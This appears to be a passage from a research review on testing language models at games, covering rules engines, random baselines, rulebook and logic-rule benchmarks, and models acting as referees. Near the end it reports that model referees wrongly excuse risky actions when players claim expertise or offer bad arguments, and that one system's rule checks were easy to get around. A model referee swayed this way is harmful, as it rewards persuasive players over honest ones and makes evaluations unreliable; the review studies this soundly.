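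To find out how much exposure to a game matters, Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate at *k* = 5 rose from 16% to 30%. They call this contamination, but improving at a game by training on good play is different from memorising the answers to a test. Some of the gain may also have come from learning the answer format. The experiment does show that two models' scores aren't comparable if only one was trained on the game.

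Private cards don't stay entirely private, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending that company the card descriptions in the prompt. New cards also don't make a wholly new kind of game. A model that has read thousands of discussions of Magic will already know that removing an attacker is often worth a card. This is fine for a test of strategy, since people also bring experience to new games. The premise holds if "new" means that the model can't have memorised the best moves, and if designers keep replacing the content.

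### Premise 5: legal play as a starting point

A rule-enforcing engine makes every language model follow the rules of the game, so the results reflect skill. The same is true of a chess tournament where everyone follows the rules and no one gets points for doing so.

A player that picks legal moves at random still wins some games against a weak opponent, and in hexfolk it even beat small language models that chose their moves from a list. A win rate of 35% is therefore little evidence of skill until we know how often the random player wins.

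Alrashed and colleagues conclude that their models play worse than a random player, but they show that player's results only on a graph, without exact numbers. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their parsing results. Win rates rose when soft parsing replaced random moves with moves the models had mentioned, so those moves were probably better than random. Exact numbers for the random player would help settle this.

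Ratings also don't show how a model compares with random play. In Plomecka and colleagues' tables for single games, the worst model gets a rating of zero, whether it played far better than random or worse. Adding a player that chooses legal moves at random to the pool would fix this and cost very little.

With a fixed opponent, a simple formula does the job:

Adjusted score = (*W* − *R*) / (*S* − *R*)

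Here *W* is the model's win rate, *R* is the random legal player's, and *S* is the win rate of a strong reference player, such as a good game-playing program. All three must play the same opponent under the same rules, and a draw counts as half a win. The model scores 0 if it does as well as the random player and 1 if it does as well as the reference player. *LMGAME-BENCH* uses a similar formula to measure how well models reorder shuffled frames of Super Mario Bros.

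Suppose the random player wins 20% of its games, the reference wins 80% and the model wins 35%. The adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 0.25, so the model's win rate is a quarter of the way from the random player's to the reference's. A model that won 14% would score −0.10.

Errors in the baseline carry over into the score. If the random player's 20% comes from 50 games, its standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. Raising or lowering the baseline by that much changes the first model's score to 0.17 or 0.32. Random players take very little compute to run, so there is no good reason to stop at 50 games.

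### What follows from the premises

If every model uses the same harness, the games are fresh and there is a random baseline, the argument shows that engines are good for comparing choices among legal moves. It doesn't show that the agent knows the rules. In TCG-Bench, a model that answered every prompt with nonsense would finish every game with no illegal moves played, because the engine would choose all its moves at random. Its adjusted score would be about 0, the same as that of a model that knew every rule but had no idea which legal move to prefer.

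## Reading and applying rules with no checker present

The argument for unaided tests is that learning rules from a text and applying them to a new situation is an ability in itself, and an engine that supplies the legal moves does part of that work for the model. Peper and colleagues make this argument for tabletop games. Thousands of these games are released each year, often with long and peculiar rulebooks, and most are played away from a computer. A model that helps first-time players has to find the relevant rule and work out how it applies to the pieces on the table, without a program to check its answers.

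The main objection to such a test is that it measures too many things at once. A model that understands the rules may still answer wrongly because it misread the picture of the board, lost track of a clause in a very long prompt, or added up the points incorrectly. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (Wang, Zhuang and Wu, 2025) addresses this by testing perception, question answering, rule following and full play separately. Other researchers have kept the tasks together and looked for the causes of errors afterwards.

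### Five board games and their rulebooks

The tabletop-game benchmark LudoBench contains 638 handwritten questions about five games. It is unrelated to Jain and Kumar's benchmark on the dice game Ludo.

| Game | Rulebook pages | Separate rules | Difficulty (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdomino | 4 | 35 | 1.2 |
| Carcassonne | 8 | 39 | 1.9 |
| Catan | 16 | 44 | 2.3 |
| Res Arcana | 12 | 112 | 2.6 |
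| Pax Renaissance | 44 | 247 | 4.6 |

Each question comes with one or more images of a game in progress. Peper and colleagues left out hidden information and chance, so that every question has exactly one right answer. Perception questions, such as how many crowns are in the picture, need no knowledge of the rules. Rule questions require the model to apply the rulebook to the picture, for instance to work out a player's score. Optimisation questions ask for the best result a player can reach within a turn or so.

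The researchers tested nine models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Each model answered the questions with the rulebook as text, with the rulebook as page images, and with no rulebook. Three students with a hobbyist's experience of games also answered them.

| Type of question | Questions | Average of nine models | Hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 200 | 63% | 97% |
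| Applying rules | 200 | 36% | 89% |
| Short optimisation | 238 | 8% | 82% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because their averages include the runs with no rulebook, while the hobbyists always had one. But even the best model averaged only about 76% on perception and less than 13% on optimisation.

Peper and colleagues' published results cover only these nine models, so they can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. Newer models have become much better at one unfamiliar board game. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model gets the rulebook of a fairly obscure card-based game and plays the opening part ten times. In early experiments, models scored well below an expert and hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Epoch AI has seen average scores above the median human's. However, models get more help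 in this test because a game engine runs the rules. The game also needs little spatial reasoning, so weak vision doesn't hold them back. The 2025 scores probably understate what current models can learn from a rulebook, but nobody can tell by how much without rerunning the unaided test.

### How much poor vision could explain

Suppose a model understands every rule perfectly but reads pictures only as well as the nine models did on average. If each rule question depends on two independent readings of the picture, the model will answer 0.63², or about 40%, of them correctly. If each optimisation question depends on five, it will answer 0.63⁵, or about 10%, of them correctly. These figures are close to the nine models' actual scores of 36% and 8%. The same calculation for the hobbyists gives 94% and 85%, close to their actual 89% and 82%.

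This shows that the averages are compatible with the objection, but not that vision caused the errors, because real questions don't consist of a fixed number of independent readings. Someone has to examine individual answers to find out what went wrong.

### Scoring a kingdom

Kingdomino has the shortest rulebook of the five. Each player builds a kingdom of up to 5 × 5 squares from dominoes that each show two squares of terrain. A territory is a group of matching squares that touch along their edges. Its score is the number of squares multiplied by the number of crowns in it.

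Peper and colleagues illustrate the three types of question with one small kingdom and four spare tiles:

1. There are six crowns in the picture. To count them, a model only has to see them.
2. The kingdom scores 3 points. It has one mine square with two crowns (1 × 2) and one lake square with one crown (1 × 1), and its other territories have no crowns, so they score nothing.
3. Tile D adds the most points. Tile A has no crown and adds nothing, while tile B adds one forest square with one crown, for 1 point. Tile C has a lake, but it would touch the existing lake only at a corner, so it also adds 1 point. Tile D joins a crowned swamp square to an existing swamp square, for 2 × 1 = 2 points.

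A model will overvalue tile C if it thinks territories can join diagonally or if it misjudges where the lake is, and its answer would look the same in either case.

A full optimisation question from the benchmark is much harder. The blue player has 17 points, from five connected grassland squares with three crowns (15) and one swamp square with two (2). Blue has claimed one domino and must choose another from E, F, G and H before the game ends. Filling the 5 × 5 grid earns a bonus of 5 points, and having the castle in the centre earns 10. Two dominoes can't fill the grid, but they can centre the castle. Domino H also extends the grassland to six squares with four crowns. The final score is 38, with 24 from grassland, 2 from swamp, 2 from wheat fields and 10 from the castle.

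OpenAI's o1, which had the rulebook as images, chose domino G and predicted that Blue would go from 36 points to 57. It got the starting score wrong, counted a bonus that Blue couldn't get, and considered dominoes that weren't available. It also split domino G in half and put the halves in different places, which is impossible with a real domino. A rules engine would have rejected this move, and o1 could have tried again, but with no engine here, the move contributed to a wrong answer.

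### Finding a rule and using it

Peper and colleagues checked GPT-4o's work on 30 rule questions about Pax Renaissance to see where its answers went wrong. They recorded whether the model found the relevant rule and whether it answered correctly.

| Rulebook | Found the rule | Correct after finding it | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 30 |
| Text | 22 of 30 | 14 of 22 | 16 of 30 |
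| Page images | 27 of 30 | 15 of 27 | 15 of 30 |

GPT-4o found five more rules when given the page images than when given the text, but it gave one fewer correct answer, so finding the rule was not enough to answer correctly.

Some of these errors support the objection. In one case, GPT-4o correctly stated that blue pawns on the map represent concessions, a kind of trading right, but counted four when there were two. In another, it needed to identify a symbol on a card, but the text version of the rulebook lacked the drawings that explain the symbols, so skill with rules would not have helped.

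Other errors were about the rules themselves. In a Kingdomino question, a model read the board correctly but counted only the grassland squares next to a crown instead of the whole connected territory, so it answered 11 points instead of 17. Models also seemed to copy from the rulebook's worked examples. Qwen2.5-VL 32B, studied separately from the main nine models, reported a blue concession between Hungary and Byzantium that wasn't on the board but does appear in exactly that place in a rulebook example.

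Peper and colleagues explain on the project's website that the runs with no rulebook are meant to isolate what a model learned about a game in training. Every model did better with the text rulebook than with none, and the largest gains were nearly 7%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Page images of the rulebook helped the GPT and Claude models but made the two Gemini 2.5 models worse. These averages understate how much a rulebook helps, because almost a third of the questions are about perception and don't need one. Scores without a rulebook also don't reflect only prior knowledge, because GPT-4o gave three of its four correct answers about Pax Renaissance without the relevant rule. It must have guessed or reached them some other way.

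### The same picture under the opposite rule

A cleaner way to control for poor vision is to keep the picture the same and change the rule. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) gave 14 models pictures of finished games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes, and asked who had won or lost. Half the prompts gave the usual rule, and half reversed it so that, for example, three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe.

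When the models answered without reasoning first, they were right 67.1% of the time under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. There were two players and no draws, so guessing would give 50%. Misreading the board may explain many of the errors under the usual rules, but it can't explain the gap of nearly 15 points, because the boards were identical. When Alam replaced the pictures with text boards, the gap was still about 11 points.

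The cause seems to be the word "winner". When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words "KAP" and "POM", accuracy was 65.4% under the usual rules and 63.1% under the reversed ones. When the prompt added that KAP was the favourable outcome, accuracy under the reversed rules fell back to 53.5%. The models could apply the unfamiliar rule to the board, but they tended to revert to the familiar one when the wording suggested winning.

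Reasoning step by step raised accuracy a great deal, to 85.0% and 74.1%, but did not close the gap. GPT-5.2 had the best results without reasoning, 88.0% and 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better under the reversed rules.

### Rules written as logic

A test can also omit the pictures and state the rules so precisely that nobody can dispute what they mean. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) did this in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, using Game Description Language (GDL), which researchers originally used to give game-playing programs the rules of games that were new to them.

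A GDL file describes a game as a set of facts and rules. The fact `(location pacman 5 3)` places Pac-Man at column 5, row 3, say. A rule derives new facts from existing ones. This one empties a square when a piece leaves it:

`(<= (next (cell ?x ?y blank)) (does ?player (move ?piece ?x ?y ?newx ?newy)))`

The arrow means "if", and words that begin with a question mark are variables. Other rules use the keyword `init` to set the starting position and `legal` to define which actions a player may take. A fact carries over to the next state only if a rule renews it, and anything the rules don't produce is false.

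A simulator can apply such rules mechanically, so it can compute the exact state after any sequence of moves and list every legal action. Świechowski and colleagues used the simulator only to prepare and mark the questions. The models received the GDL file and had to read and apply the rules themselves.

The researchers tested four models on 35 games and measured how closely each answer matched the simulator's. If *Y* is the correct set of facts and *Y′* the model's, the overlap is

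|*Y* ∩ *Y′*| / |*Y* ∪ *Y′*|

A model that gets 19 of 20 facts right and adds a false one still scores 19/21, or about 0.90, even though one wrong fact can put a piece on the wrong square for the rest of the game. The table therefore shows the share of answers that were exactly right.

| Model | State after one move | List of every legal action | State after five moves from the start | Five legal moves of its own choice and the resulting state |
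|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

Applying a known move was easier than listing all the legal ones. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact state after a move 85% of the time but produced a complete and correct list of legal moves only 15% of the time. Its lists usually included most of the legal moves, with an average overlap of 0.78.

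### What happens over several moves

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell steadily as the sequence of moves grew longer.

| Moves from the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 83.7% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9% | 66.1% | 63.4% | 60.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 34.7% | 40.7% | 37.7% | 37.9% | 38.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers fell by about 4%, in relative terms, with each extra move. This is close to its 4.4% error rate on single moves, so its errors seem to have accumulated roughly as independent mistakes would.

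GPT-OSS 120B, by contrast, was right 80.6% of the time after one move when the prompt included the current state, but only 34.7% when it had to work out the starting position from the rules. After that, longer sequences made little difference. Much of its trouble apparently came from setting up the board rather than updating it, although the two tasks also used different positions.

Some of these failures are technicalities. In two small versions of checkers, the starting position includes facts about the white squares, which no piece ever uses. No rule carries these facts forward, so the simulator drops them after the first move. Models often kept them, which a human player would consider harmless. In these games, Gemini 2.5 Pro was always right when it had the current state, but it was never right after one move from the start.

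In other cases, the models followed a rule that didn't exist. The description of a trading game called *farmers* left out a rule that common sense would suggest: a player who acquires one kind of goods loses any goods of another kind. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description had mistakes, it pointed out the omission. But when it had to work out what happened next in the game, it applied the missing rule anyway.

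### Hiding the names

A model that sees the word "rook" may move the piece as rooks move in chess, whatever the GDL rules specify. To test for this, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in each game while keeping the logic the same. They used numbered placeholders such as "term12", random strings such as "AoinIj6", or unrelated words, so that "cell" became "openvessel". These are the shares of exactly correct states after five moves:

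| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% |
| Unrelated words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% |

The paper calls the overall drop mild and concludes that strong models can reason without familiar names. This is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose drop with random strings wasn't statistically significant, but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which lost at least three quarters of its correct answers. Real words with the wrong meaning caused the largest drop in all three models, much as the word "winner" misled models in Alam's experiment.

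Familiar names also mattered more in longer sequences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten.

GDL is text, so poor vision can't explain these results, though long prompts may explain some of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in games with more rules for updating the state (a correlation of −0.60 across the 35 games). Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was more closely related to how deeply the rules depended on one another (−0.53), which has more to do with reasoning than with length. These correlations can't establish a cause, since games with many rules tend to be complicated in other ways too.

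### A race that a model could describe but not follow

The remaining part of the objection is arithmetic. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested it in August 2026 while studying how language models behave in a simple game about competing AI companies. In each round, each company chooses Safe development, which advances it by 1, or Unsafe development, which advances it by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but it may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is

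maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / total rounds)

With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in four rounds out of eight has a 30% chance of losing everything.

An engine runs the race, so a model only has to name one of two actions, both always legal. Pham and colleagues point out that a valid action is therefore no evidence that the model understands the game. Before interpreting any behaviour, they asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, 41 questions about the race in several versions and collected 685 answers.

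| Type of question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Arithmetic was clearly part of the problem. The model answered 52.1% of questions correctly without help and 75.6% when the prompt included a verified calculator result. The paper doesn't break these results down by type of question, so the improvement may have come mostly from the payoff calculations rather than from keeping track of the race.

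Confusing wording doesn't seem to have been a major cause of the errors, since rephrasing a question changed whether the answer was correct in only 3 of 41 pairs. Formatting didn't cause the errors either. Only 32.1% of the answers followed the requested format, but the researchers' program could still read all of them, and the researchers marked format and correctness separately.

A further experiment shows that a model can choose valid actions while failing to track the state of the game. The researchers ran 768 races in which the model answered with the code letters P and Q instead of Safe and Unsafe. All 13,680 decisions ended in a readable action. But when they tested the model's understanding of this version, it updated the state correctly only 12.5% of the time, a problem that the race log alone would not have shown.

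This check is a good idea, but Pham and colleagues applied it only to Qwen2.5-7B. They also analyse how Claude Opus 5 and six other models played the race, without the same evidence that those models could follow it.

### Stating a rule, applying it once, and applying it throughout

These results support distinguishing three abilities that people often treat as one when they say that a model "knows the rules". A model can state a rule if it can repeat or find it when asked. It can apply the rule once if it can work out what the rule implies for a state that someone else has described correctly. It can apply the rule throughout a game if it can work out what the rule implies at every move, using its own record of the state.

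Qwen2.5-7B could state the rules of the race almost perfectly, but it often failed to apply them even once. Pham and colleagues describe its weakness as a failure to use rules over time, but in their results, updating the state after a single round was already among the things it did worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually apply GDL rules once, and lost accuracy mainly when it had to set up a game and follow it for several moves. Testing only whether the models knew the rules would have missed both weaknesses.

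The kind of help worth giving also depends on how a model fails. A model that can't state a rule needs the rulebook. One that can apply a rule once but later loses track of the game may need only an accurate display of the current state, which a program can provide without listing legal moves. Neither the rulebook nor the display is likely to be enough for a model that can state a rule but can't apply it.

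### Answering questions is not yet playing

In the tabletop LudoBench, the GDL tasks and the questions about the race, no program corrects the model before it answers. But these are sets of questions with known answers, and a model can do well on them without being able to play a game by itself.

Asking a model how many valid places there are for a tile prompts it to check the placement rules. During a game, the model has to identify which rules apply without such a question. DeepSeek-R1 had this difficulty in Liu and colleagues' chess tests, where it could list a piece's legal moves almost perfectly but still chose illegal ones.

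Each new question also starts from a correct position, so a model that miscounts the crowns in one Kingdomino question still gets an accurate picture in the next. In free-form play, the model would carry a wrong score or a misplaced domino into its next turn.

The GDL task in which models chose their own five moves comes closest to play, since each move depended on the model's own idea of the state. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct state 65% of the time when it was given the five moves, but only 10% of the time when it also had to choose legal ones. In checkers, its accuracy rose from 65% to 85%, perhaps because it could choose moves that were easy to follow. The model still made the moves for every player, so it never had to deal with an opponent whose idea of the state differed from its own.

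## Language models and people as referees

When two players disagree about the state of the game and there is no rules engine to settle it, a person or another language model has to. Either can rule on actions that no programmer foresaw, which an engine can't do. But either can lose track of the state, give in to a persuasive player, or rule differently on the same action twice.

### From tables to judgement

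Armies already faced this choice in 1824, when the Prussian officer Georg von Reisswitz showed his king a war game. Players commanded troops on a map by sending written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces, rolled dice for each fight and looked up the losses in a table. The umpire also kept track of troops the enemy couldn't see and ruled on situations the rules didn't cover.

Later versions added more rules, and by the 1870s the army couldn't find enough umpires. Lieutenant Wilhelm Jacob Meckel complained that the rules slowed the game, kept umpires from using their expertise and could never cover everything that happens in a battle. In 1876, General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting the umpire decide everything. This "free" war game was quicker and easier to learn than Reisswitz's "rigid" one, and players could try anything a real officer might order.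 But two umpires could give the same order different results, and players had no table to check a ruling against.

Language models have revived free-form games. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) showed that they make it possible to automate games in which players can do more than pick from a menu. Earlier automation efforts had largely ignored such games. A referee still has to decide whether each move works, and in *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much the referee's freedom affects the result.

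Epstein used a game about AI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Players in roles such as investigator and regulator took 378 actions from a fixed script. Each action came with a claimed chance of success and a list of arguments for and against. The referee turned these into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept every die roll the same, so only the ruling could change the outcome.

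Under the rigid method, a formula sets the target:

round((100 − claimed percentage) / 5) + 1

Under the formula, an action with a claimed 60% chance of success needs a 9, and the roll gets a bonus or penalty of up to 3, depending on the balance of arguments. In Epstein's example, the player rolls 10, adds 2 and succeeds. Under the free method, a language model chooses the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro set it at 12 with no bonus, so the same roll failed. Under a semi-rigid method, the model starts from the formula's numbers and may adjust them.

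Epstein then ran the same referees again on the same actions. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Change of referee | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, second run | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, second run | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Claude Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

With free judgement, asking the same model again changed nearly as many outcomes as asking another company's model. The second runs took place six weeks after the first, so model updates may explain some of the changes between runs.

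The formula passed 271 actions and Claude Opus 5, judging freely, passed 280, but they disagreed on 47. Claude passed 28 actions that the formula failed, and failed 19 that the formula passed. The choice of referee would therefore matter to a player whose plan depended on one of those 47 actions, but a tester who compared only the totals would miss the difference.

Epstein points out that consistent rulings can still be inaccurate. The rigid method, for example, always gives the same ruling, but it uses the player's own estimate of the odds, so a player who claims a 95% chance of success needs to roll only a 2 or higher.

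### Keeping the world up to date

An umpire also has to say what the battlefield looks like after each order. This is the next state, *T(s, a)*, in the earlier notation.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could work out the results of players' actions in 31 small text games. The model received a list of every object and its properties, the rules and one action, and had to write out the new state. For example, if a player turns on a tap above a cup, the direct change is that the tap is on, and the cup then fills with water as a result. GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes correctly, but only 49.7% of the changes that followed from them. When it had to predict both together, it was right at most 59.9% of the time.

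At that rate, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming that every step changes something and that errors are independent. GPT-4 did better on steps that change nothing, but still got at least a quarter of them wrong.

Four of the researchers did the task on the five games where GPT-4 had been weakest, and got 80% right. Their lowest score was 50%, in a game about clean energy. GPT-4 got 49% on the same questions, but the researchers had chosen them so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time.

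Training helps a great deal in orderly worlds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared general models, which saw three examples, with a small model trained on tens of thousands of recorded games. These are the shares of exactly correct next states in simulated housework (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop):

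| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

The TextWorld figures are probably too low, since correct answers counted as wrong if they were worded differently. But a further test found real errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play TextWorld with the trained model as the referee, then replayed its actions in the real game. GPT-4o mini won every game with the model as referee, but only 69% of those games were also wins in the replay. False wins are worse for a test than random mistakes because they make the player look better than it is.

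Refereeing is harder with several players. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect together. One unit can support another's attack, but an attack on the supporting unit can cancel that support, so one order may determine whether several others succeed. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the board and everyone's orders, and asked them for the next board.

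| Referee | All phases | Movement phases | Other phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.5% | 10.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 65.1% | 30.8% | 100.0% |
| Assume that every order succeeds | 51.1% | 4.8% | 98.2% |

Overall, GPT-6 Sol did worse than assuming that every order works. It ran at low reasoning effort and without a map, so these figures probably understate what it can do. It placed most units correctly, but a single misplaced unit made the whole board count as wrong. Even one misplaced unit matters, though, because the next turn starts from that board. When GPT-6 Sol continued from its own predictions for five steps, it scored 83.4 on individual units, compared with 96.4 when it received the true board at each step.

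Language models can lose track of the state of even a very simple game. One test in *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) used a simplified Mario who is always in one of four states, such as "small" or "fire". GPT-4.1 had the rules for moving between states, but its accuracy still fell as the list of actions grew longer, particularly when it didn't reason step by step.

### Dungeons and Dragons with code behind the screen

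One response is to split the referee's job and have code handle the parts that need exactness. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) argues for this split by describing the problems with using one prompt to narrate the world, voice every character and apply the rules. The model can assert any change, and contradictions build up because nothing checks them. The system it proposes keeps the state of the world in files instead.

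Dungeons and Dragons is a natural place to try this. Players say what their characters do, and a Dungeon Master tells the story, plays the monsters and applies the rules, with dice deciding uncertain actions. Designers have divided the work in several ways:

- In the set-up that Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin (2025), in *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?*, studied, a program called Avrae rolls the dice and tracks the characters, and the model only writes commands for it.
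- *DungeonBench* (2026) gives the model a set of legal options in combat, along with tools for looking up spells and conditions. This is enforced play with a rulebook to hand.
- Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) let models act as Dungeon Master, players and monsters in *Setting the DC*, but connected them to software tools for running the fight.

In the last of these, players check possible actions with the tools and propose moves for the Dungeon Master to carry out. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers ran 27 combat scenarios with fixed random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the tools most reliably, ahead of GPT-4o and well ahead of DeepSeek-V3. All three are now old models. UC San Diego, where the researchers work, lists full campaigns as a next step. Those will be harder to referee, because combat has the most exact rules in the game and much of the rest depends on the Dungeon Master's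 judgement.

*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) goes further in that direction by having one language model judge whether a player's action fits the rules and the story, and another narrate. Code still rolls the die in fights and stores notes for each square of the map, so that a broken object stays broken. Nine experienced players tried it, and the judge rejected at least one action from each of them. Six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate, but six also said the checks were fairly easy or easy to get around. Berlaimont and colleagues treat the feedback as evidence that the system can follow the rules, but the ease of getting around the checks suggests that it follows them mainly when players cooperate. Their models, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, were also old and mostly small.

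The same division of labour appears outside role-playing. *Zugwise* (2026), a tool that reads handwritten chess scoresheets, relies on an ordinary chess program to check legality and track the position. One reason is that a language model may replace an unclear move with a plausible one that the player never wrote. A referee that did this would silently correct players' mistakes.

### The host that has no secret word

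Reisswitz's umpire had to remember where hidden troops were, but a language model acting as referee may have nowhere to store hidden information. In hangman, for example, the host thinks of a secret word and the player guesses its letters. A model hosting the game may choose a word in its private reasoning, but chat software usually discards that reasoning after each turn. On the next turn, the model has only the public conversation, which doesn't contain the word.

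*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't work reliably. Suppose the player has guessed A and E, and the board shows "_ A _ E", which fits both GAME and CAKE. The player now guesses M. If the word is GAME, the host must fill in the third letter, and if it is CAKE, the host must say that there is no M. But the host's reply depends only on the conversation so far and the new guess, which are the same in both cases. Each reply therefore has the same probability whichever word it is, so the host can't be certain to answer correctly for both.

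The proof requires that the host could have chosen either word. A host that always picked GAME would be consistent, but the proof would not apply to it.

This failure is hard to catch because each reply may fit some word even if the host never chose one. Baldelli and colleagues therefore copied the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they asked the host to reveal its word. In the others, they tested five candidate words that fit the board, including the revealed one, asking whether each was the chosen word. The host passed only if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. Each figure below comes from 50 games.

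| What the host keeps between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Four existing memory systems | 0–6% | 6–14% | 2–6% | 2–8% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |

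The existing memory systems didn't help because they store what the players have said, and nobody had said the secret word. The private notes worked and were usually under 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text.

A model can reveal a secret even when it has somewhere to store it. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. With notes rewritten every turn, GPT-OSS 120B passed 96% of the time, but Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of the time and tended to give the illness away.

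Baldelli and colleagues also saw the hangman failure in the late-2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. A newer model would have the same problem if its software discarded the secret. A harness that preserves reasoning between requests, like the one that helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, should avoid it.

### Judging another player's move

Judging a move can be easier than making one, because a judge only has to decide whether a proposed move *a* belongs to *L(s)*, while a player has to find a good move among the legal ones. Anyone can check a 31-move solution to the 8-puzzle by sliding the tiles one at a time, but finding that solution takes a search. A judge also doesn't need to list every legal move, which Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely managed to do in chess.

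This advantage depends on the judge knowing the correct game state. A judge that reconstructs the board from the conversation can lose track of the same pawn as the player. The advantage also shrinks when the rule is hard to apply. In chess, judge and player have to trace the same lines of attack to see that a piece is shielding its king. In Diplomacy, the judge has the harder job, because a player can write a valid order without knowing what anyone else has ordered, while the judge has to resolve all the orders together.

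*GENSTRAT* (2026), a test of strategic reasoning, found that 32 of its rulebooks left out a detail needed to run the game, such as which card a player loses in a forced discard. Its engine applies the same ruling every time, but a language model as referee would have to make one up and remember it for the rest of the game.

The best measurements of referees' accuracy come from Call of Cthulhu, a horror role-playing game in which risky actions require a dice roll and routine ones don't. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models whether each of 5,376 actions needed a roll. Language models wrote the scenarios, and people who run the game checked them. Chen and colleagues left out social skills such as persuasion because human referees disagree too much about them.

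The researchers described the same action in several ways. A plain version might be "I try to climb the wall". Another claims expertise, a third plays down the risk, and a fourth offers a bad argument, for example that rough bricks make the climb easy. The table shows how often judges wrongly let a risky action succeed without a roll.

| Judge | Plain | Claimed expertise | Risk played down | Bad argument |
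|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 3.6% | 9.6% | 6.8% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

If errors are independent, a judge with the average error rates would wrongly excuse at least one of ten risky actions from a roll in 31% of games when the player describes the actions plainly, and in 85% when the player adds bad arguments. The opposite error, demanding a roll for a routine action, happened only 0.08% of the time. The mistakes therefore favour the player, especially one who argues. A model that explains its moves at length could score better on rule-following than a terse one that makes the same moves.

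### When player and judge make the same mistake

A judge's average accuracy doesn't say how well it will catch a particular player's errors. Let *e* be the share of a player's moves that are illegal, and *m* the share of those illegal moves that the judge misses. The share of all moves that are illegal and go unnoticed is *e* × *m*. If the judge never rejects a legal move, the player's recorded legality is

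1 − *e*(1 − *m*)

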